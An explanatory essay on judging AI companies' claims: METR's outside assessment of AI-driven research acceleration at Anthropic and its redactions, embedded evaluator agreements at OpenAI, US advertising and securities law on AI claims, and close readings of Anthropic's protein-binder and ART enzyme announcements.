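The security firms that reviewed Claude Mythos's bug reports score poorly on the first two questions, because Anthropic hired them and sent them its most severe findings. They may still have judged each report fairly.

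Doing well on all four is hard. A customer who tests a public product can publish anything but sees only the product, while an evaluator inside the company sees far more but usually has to accept limits on publishing. An independent evaluator may also lack skill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

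### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare outside check of the claim that AI is speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage.

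METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
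| Other reasonable analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much the benchmarks can show. METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgement.

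Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 2 times.

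#### Twice as fast or twelve times as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa warns against confusing this with how fast the company's models improve. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

The two numbers may be compatible, though. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires progress on methods to triple, from one unit to three.

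That progress depends on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

This makes the staff's answer less absurd than it sounds, but its agreement with Cotra's result is only weak evidence that it is right. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her simple model.

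#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR says the company used this right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to say when it had relied on redacted evidence, and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks.

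The redactions make the conclusion harder to check without making it wrong. Several other facts bear on how far to trust METR's judgement:

- Its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed.
- One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.
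- Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this.
- METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. An evaluator can therefore depend on a company without taking its money.

The report is good evidence that progress had sped up, but weaker evidence for any particular number or for how much AI contributed.

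Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But companies may redact more from evaluations of how they improve their models, because those details are probably worth more to rivals than details of how they supervise their agents.

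#### A claim that was too modest

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

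The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

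The public statement here was too modest, while readers of company announcements mostly look out for exaggeration. A company that wants customers to admire its agents may also prefer a low figure where a high one would trigger its safety rules or worry regulators. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since its private estimate was also below 2, but it did not say publicly how uncertain that estimate was. Before adjusting a company's number downwards, readers should therefore consider whether the company would prefer it to be too high or too low.

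Anthropic's February report had also drawn criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section matching the one in the August report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey.

### The terms of access

In October, two months after the acceleration assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

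OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms unusually fully and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares them with the terms of METR's acceleration assessment:

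| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but free model usage | None, but OpenAI provides computing and equipment |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Unreleased models | Scores and internal records, no direct testing | Direct testing of at least one |
| Further requests | Anthropic could decline them | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish the decisions |
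| Redactions | Anthropic could remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR could publish its main conclusions | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The last row is a serious limit for readers, because they can't test unreleased models themselves. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them. That may improve OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't help the public check OpenAI's claims.

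The other three agreements differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's conditions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

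METR is to study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

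The OpenAI assessments all concern safety. None of them covers how many mathematics problems a model failed to solve or how many times staff helped it. Evaluators with this sort of access could check those figures in a few days, and a company that wanted readers to believe an impressive success rate could ask them to.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, also calls for outside review. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary. Readers also can't tell from an auditor's title who chose the questions or who can edit the answers.

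### Advertising law

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A company that advertises a product as "90% accurate" before testing it has broken this rule, even if a later test shows 90% accuracy.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim. The FTC considers factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. If a company advertises a particular level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", it must have at least that much.

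In one AI case, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a program that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, Workado had built the program to classify academic writing, and independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. Workado had presented a result for one task as a result for another. Under a settlement the FTC finalized in August 2025, Workado can't make accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

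This rule requires a company to have evidence, but not to publish it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so Workado's settlement mostly restricts what the company can do in future. The rule also applies less clearly to a research announcement that isn't meant to sell anything. A product page's claim that an agent "completes 80% of tasks" is clearly advertising, but a post about a new theorem may not be.

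### Securities law and the Nate case

US securities law separately protects investors by forbidding false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares. This applies to private start-ups as well as listed companies.

Nate was a shopping app meant to let users buy a product from almost any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors, telling them that AI completed the purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, brought a parallel civil case.

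Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the true automation rate was effectively zero. They say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal figures by calling them a trade secret. An indictment is only an accusation, and to convict him the government has to prove that he meant to deceive investors.

Customers could hardly have noticed whether software or a person had filled in the order form, because the product arrived either way. The purchases were real and easy to verify, but investors could not tell from this who had filled in the form. They could have found out quickly from a random sample of purchases, with a trace for each.

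The SEC has also acted against a listed company, Presto Automation, over a claim of this kind. Presto sold a voice assistant for taking drive-through orders and said that it removed the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that most of the orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no penalty. Both cases are a warning that companies can be held to account for "without human intervention" as a statement of fact. But both involved people doing most or all of the advertised work, so they don't show how a court would treat a claim about an agent that received three hints in a week.

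### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day before the Riemann announcement. The company already had a duty not to deceive its private investors. Selling shares to the public added stricter rules for the registration statement, the document in which a company describes its business before listing. If that document contains an important false statement, investors who buy shares under it can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

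The document also let readers see how Anthropic's wording changed. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended version on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing alone doesn't show whether METR's report prompted the change.

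Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports certified by senior executives. Its blog posts and executives' social media posts can also lead to lawsuits if they mislead investors about something important. For statements outside the registration statement, investors generally have to show that the company made the misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement caused their losses.

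The law gives listed companies much more protection for forecasts than for statements of fact, provided the forecasts come with meaningful warnings and aren't made in an initial public offering. For a listed company, "We expect our agents to run whole research projects next year" would usually be legally safer than "our agents ran twelve research projects last month". Courts also tend to ignore vague praise, such as calling a product revolutionary, because no reasonable investor relies on it. A precise figure in a company's filings therefore deserves more trust than vague praise in a post by its chief executive.

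Understatement can also break the law, because shareholders may sell too cheaply if a listed company plays down good news. The August claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" came before the listing, but a similar sentence today would reach people deciding whether to buy or sell shares.

### True but selective claims

These rules work best against false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud merely by staying silent, but can break it by telling a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child admitting only that he had dessert.

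Suppose a listed company's agent has completed 12 of 500 tasks:

| What the company publishes | Probable position under the securities fraud rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Usually allowed |
| "Our agent completed these 12 tasks" | True, and a problem only if it misleads investors about something important |
| "Our agent completes tasks like these reliably" | Probably misleading |
| "Our agent completed 450 of 500 tasks" | False |

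Many misleading announcements resemble the second row. A video of one good run, or a list of solved problems without the number attempted, can contain no false statements. The FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression and can treat omitting an important fact as deceptive, so it might object to some of these announcements. But neither body of law contains a general duty to report failed attempts, name a baseline or explain how the company chose its examples.

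Enforcement also takes time. According to prosecutors, Nate ran out of money in January 2023, more than two years before they charged its founder.

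## Two announcements read line by line

The law does not generally require companies to report failed attempts or name a baseline, so readers usually have to piece a claim together from the announcement, its footnotes and any technical report. Two biology announcements that Anthropic made five weeks apart are good examples to work through.

The first announcement, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), reported on 18 August that Claude had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that latches onto another protein, and many medicines work by attaching to a target this way. The second, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result on 23 September. Claude agents had searched a huge collection of genetic data and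 picked out an unusual arrangement of genes in phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

The table puts both into the full form of a claim.

| Part | Protein binders, 18 August | Enzyme system, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| System S | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, running public protein-design software | Claude Mythos 5, in pairs of agents that did and reviewed each task |
| Result R | 354 proteins that bind to their targets | A known type of enzyme beside a partner gene and a row of DNA repeats |
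| Task T | Design 30 binders per target | Find new systems of this type among 1.9 billion protein clusters |
| k of n | 354 of 1,320 designs, and 14 of 15 targets | One announced finding, from 3,564 candidate families and 19 reports |
| Help H | A prompt of about 30,000 tokens, approvals, ordering the laboratory tests | A research brief, review of the reports, direction of the later analysis, all laboratory work |
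| Cost C | Up to 12,500 GPU-hours for a run on many targets, or 2,500 per target for runs on one | 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens |
| Verifier V | Two outside companies that made and tested the proteins | Anthropic's own scientists, for part of the result |
| Baseline B | A hit rate of 10 to 15% in a public database | An estimate that experts would need weeks or months |
| Selection rule G | Every tested design counts, but one target is left out | Anthropic chose the finding after people reviewed the reports |

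The first column describes a rate claim with a proper denominator. The second describes an existence claim, so its small k matters less than what the agents found and who confirmed it.

### The protein binders

#### What went into the hit rate

Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, the two outside companies, made Claude's proteins and measured whether they stuck to their targets. Claude had generated and screened candidates by computer before submitting 30 for each target, so the 1,320 includes only designs that reached a laboratory. That number is a sensible denominator for anyone who pays for each test.

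The overall hit rate was 26.8%, but Anthropic gives separate rates for three set-ups. In two of them, a model worked on all its targets in a single 48-hour session. In the third, each target had its own 24-hour session. With 30 designs per target, a reader can work out the approximate counts:

| Set-up | Targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
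| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Left over | | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Total | | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

The leftover designs probably come from a fourth set-up, mentioned only in a footnote, in which Opus 4.8 worked on three targets one at a time. That would make exactly 90 designs. Anthropic's summary gives a range of 22% to 35% "depending on the setup", and the fourth set-up seems to fall far below that range.

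That doesn't necessarily mean Opus did badly. One of the three targets was TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups have struggled with, and another was the target that Anthropic left out of its results. If the 30 designs for that target are in the total but couldn't count as successes, the rate on the other two was about 7%. Anthropic published its experimental data, so a specialist could settle the question.

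The omitted target was the mature form of a protein called GDF-8. It clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, so the laboratories couldn't tell whether a design had bound to it. Leaving it out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only change 14 of 15 to 14 of 16. The company also kept a clear failure in its results. Claude submitted 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, and none was confirmed to bind.

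"14 of 15" is less impressive than the hit rate, because a target counted as a success if a single design bound to it. At a hit rate of 10% per design, 30 designs would produce at least one binder 96% of the time. Hit rates in this campaign ranged from 0% to 90% across targets, much more variation than this calculation assumes, but the number of successful targets is still a weak measure of how good the designs were. The 14 successes also combine results from two models. Mythos Preview failed on both TNFα and maltose-binding protein, so it succeeded on at most 13 of the 15. Opus 4.8, the less capable model overall, succeeded on TNFα, and Anthropic says it doesn't know why.

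#### A long prompt and a lot of computing

Anthropic says the campaign had "minimal human involvement" beyond the initial prompt and defines the phrase in a footnote. Staff approved some requests, such as those for network access or permission to run code. They also fixed infrastructure problems outside the sessions and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance once a session had started. The definition is good because it lists what people did, and nothing on the list looks like a hint.

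Most of the human help came earlier, during the preparation. The prompt had roughly 30,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 words of ordinary English, and Claude also received a collection of papers and other resources on protein design. The post's conclusion describes this as "minimal input", which fits the sessions much better than the preparation. Anthropic published the prompt, so other researchers can see how much expertise went into it. To measure its effect, they would have to repeat the campaign with a prompt of a few sentences.

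Claude also relied on specialist models that protein designers already use. It chose where on each target a binder should attach, combined the models to generate and refine structures, and selected the designs to test. Claude therefore did the work of the person who runs these models. Anthropic says this work can take weeks.

The computing budget was large. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip, in this case Nvidia's H100. Using 12,500 GPU-hours in 48 hours would keep about 260 chips busy throughout. Giving each of the 15 targets its own session tripled the limit to 37,500 GPU-hours. The sessions may have used less than these limits.

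The budget also affects the comparison between set-ups. Mythos Preview's hit rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but it could then use about 2.6 times as much computing on each target, and the list of targets had changed too. Concentrating on one target may have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

#### Where the 10 to 15% came from

In another footnote, Anthropic says it calculated the typical hit rate from proteinbase.com, a public database of protein designs. This database and one other large collection together hold about 770 binders from 5,700 designs, or 13.5%, according to the post. Claude's hit rate was about twice that.

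But the database is a poor control group. Its designs were for different targets, and their makers had different budgets and in many cases presumably used older software. Anthropic mostly chose targets that are common in benchmarks, so researchers already know a good deal about how to bind them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the targets, the software or the computing rather than from Claude.

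A contest run by Adaptyv Bio provides a closer comparison because the target, a protein called RBX1, was the same. People had entered 245 designs, of which about nine (3.7%) worked. 12 of Mythos Preview's 30 designs (40%) worked, and its top-ranked design beat the winning entry. However, the contestants may have had far less computing power, and the model had internet access and could have learned from earlier work on RBX1.

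Anthropic anticipated this problem. It told Claude to check that every design was original and added two targets from Adaptyv Bio's latest contests to reduce the chance that Claude would find existing successful designs in its training data or online.

The post's other experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Claude took 23 minutes to process one type of raw data from a chemical sample. The laboratory's report arrived four days after its first measurement, which makes Claude look about 250 times faster. But the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing per measurement of this type, which would make Claude more than ten times slower. Neither comparison is quite fair, because most of the four days was probably waiting time and Claude produced more than the processed data. Anthropic gives both figures, along with an estimate that a chemist's full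 analysis takes half an hour to an hour, which is the most useful baseline of the three.

#### From a binder to a drug

The 354 binders vary greatly in strength. Anthropic calls a binder high-affinity if its dissociation constant, a measure that is lower for tighter binding, is below 10 nanomolar. Claude achieved this for at least six targets. Its three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein that researchers use as a test, were much weaker, and the weakest had constants around a hundred times the cut-off. All 354 binders count equally towards the hit rate. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the hit rates and strengths, so the numbers may change.

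Even a tight binder may be useless as a medicine. It can attach to a protein without blocking what the protein does, break down too quickly in the body, provoke an immune reaction or fail to reach the right tissue. Opus 4.8 designed some TNFα binders that work on the human, monkey and mouse versions of the protein. This would make animal studies easier, but it doesn't show that the binders reduce inflammation in any animal. Anthropic says that small binders like these aren't a standard type of drug and that designing one is only the first step.

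The strongest sentence the evidence supports is roughly this:

> Two Claude models designed 1,320 proteins using a detailed prompt, existing protein-design software and a large computing budget. Outside laboratories found that 354 of the proteins bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

The most important missing fact is the hit rate that specialists would get with the same software and computing on the same targets. If they got 25%, Claude would mainly be saving them weeks of work, but if they got 12%, it would also be making better designs than they do.

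### The enzyme system

#### What the agents found

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

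The announced finding came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, ART has a row of DNA repeats. In CRISPR, the bacterium makes RNA guides from this row.

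Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the phage makes distinct short RNAs from the repeats. In data other researchers had already published, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That suggests the repeats have a function, but the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

Early coverage went further. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) quotes a news story that described "enzymes that work in a new way", but nobody had shown how these enzymes work. The same sentence credited biologists who "had used artificial intelligence", while the headline credited the AI with the discovery.

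The size of the search is also easy to misread. Anthropic's post mentions roughly 950 agents, and its technical report counts 949 agent sessions. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours, which would be more than two years of agent time. But the agents opened new tasks during the search, so many sessions must have started partway through, and the sessions averaged only about 227,000 tokens each. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the whole search would have cost about $11,000. Claude's price may differ, but a university could probably afford a search of this size.

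The cost per useful finding depends on what became of the other 18 reports and on whether Anthropic had run similar searches before. The method is very productive if ten of the 19 reports were equally promising, but a laboratory would have to spend much more expert time per finding if the other 18 were worthless.

#### Four descriptions of the human help

Anthropic described its scientists' part in several ways. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects most of them:

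| Where | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the post | "only high-level direction from our scientists" | The discovery in general |
| Later in the post | "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" | Everything the scientists did |
| Technical report | "without human intervention", then "the authors directed the analysis" | The search, then the follow-up |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" | The finding |

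The technical report is the most informative because it divides the work into two phases. People didn't intervene during the search, but afterwards they read the agents' reports and directed further analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. The post's statement that their involvement was limited to the prompt and the laboratory doesn't fit well with this second phase. The statement would be accurate if it covered only the search, and "initial prompt" suggests the writer may have meant that, but someone who read only the post couldn't know this.

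Amodei, the company's chief executive, used looser wording than the report, but in this case he overstated the autonomy less than the company's blog post did.

The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), also has a bold title. Its abstract concludes more cautiously that language models can detect anomalies autonomously and drive analyses that "initiate" discoveries. That verb fits the evidence better than the title's "discover".

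#### The biologist who already knew

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He says the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, but it hadn't published its findings.

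The team had also been using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. In an Anadolu Agency interview that Sabah published as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre says extensions gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. He suspects that Anthropic may have used this material to train later models, but says he can't be sure that it influenced the result. The Irish Times ran a New York Times story on his account as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

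Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, because his team hadn't published. The other two points, if true, rule out the most obvious ways his work could have reached the search. The denial is firmer than OpenAI's in the Navier–Stokes dispute, but it would be firmer still if Anthropic confirmed that "user transcripts" includes files and messages Claude reads through extensions.

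Mestre stresses that the overlap involves the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families. This is strong evidence that both teams found the same thing, but weak evidence that one learned it from the other. Two independent searches would also end at the same genes, because that is where the repeats are. An overlap in something nature doesn't determine, such as the team's nickname, an arbitrary cut-off or a mistake in its notes, would be more suspicious.

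The agents' traces offer some evidence for independence. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognised the repeats while reading DNA sequences directly, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This explains how an agent could notice the pattern once it looked at the right stretch of DNA. It is weaker evidence about why the agent looked there, and a vague memory from training could have influenced that choice.

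There is no public evidence so far that Mestre's work reached the model, and the company has directly denied that it did. The agents most likely found the repeats independently. An outside search of the training data could test this, as it could in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

Who was first is a separate question from whether anyone copied. Mestre's team may well have noticed the repeats first, though Anthropic appears to have been the first to describe them publicly. Dated files from Copenhagen could confirm his account without showing that Anthropic did anything wrong. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Mestre is giving up Claude altogether over the dispute.

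#### Whether to call it a discovery

Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the technical report before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology. His opinion carries weight because he knows this kind of system well, but Anthropic chose to quote it in its own announcement.

Other biologists were less impressed. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If so, the arrangement was less surprising than the word "novel" suggests, but also easier to find without Mestre's files. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Amodei mentioned a somewhat similar system that a Stanford team had found. Only the description of the enzyme, partner gene and repeats as one system seems to be new in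 the public record.

A biologist argued more broadly, in a widely shared post, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Anthropic's best answer is the history of CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as an odd set of repeats. But the examples at the start of Anthropic's post are all oddities that later became important, and a fair comparison would include the many that didn't. CRISPR shows that such a finding can be worth following up, but it doesn't show how likely the finding is to lead anywhere.

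Mestre also objects to the word "autonomous", because people gave Claude a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted research even if Claude found the system without any help from his work. This is partly a matter of definition, since human biologists also rely on databases that others have built. But he is right that people made several of the important choices, including which family of enzymes to search.

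Calling ART a discovery is defensible if the word means noticing and describing something that nobody had published. It is misleading if readers take it to mean a new biological mechanism. A sentence that avoids the problem would be:

> Claude agents were asked to look for new reverse transcriptase systems. Within a day, they picked out an arrangement of genes and DNA repeats that nobody appears to have described in print. Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs.

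Learning what ART does, starting with whether its enzyme is active, would change this assessment most. ART's function is completely open, and it could turn out to be a new way to cut or copy DNA, or another odd stretch of a virus's genome with no practical use. Proof that Mestre's unpublished work had reached the model would change who deserves the credit, but Anthropic's denial makes that fairly unlikely.
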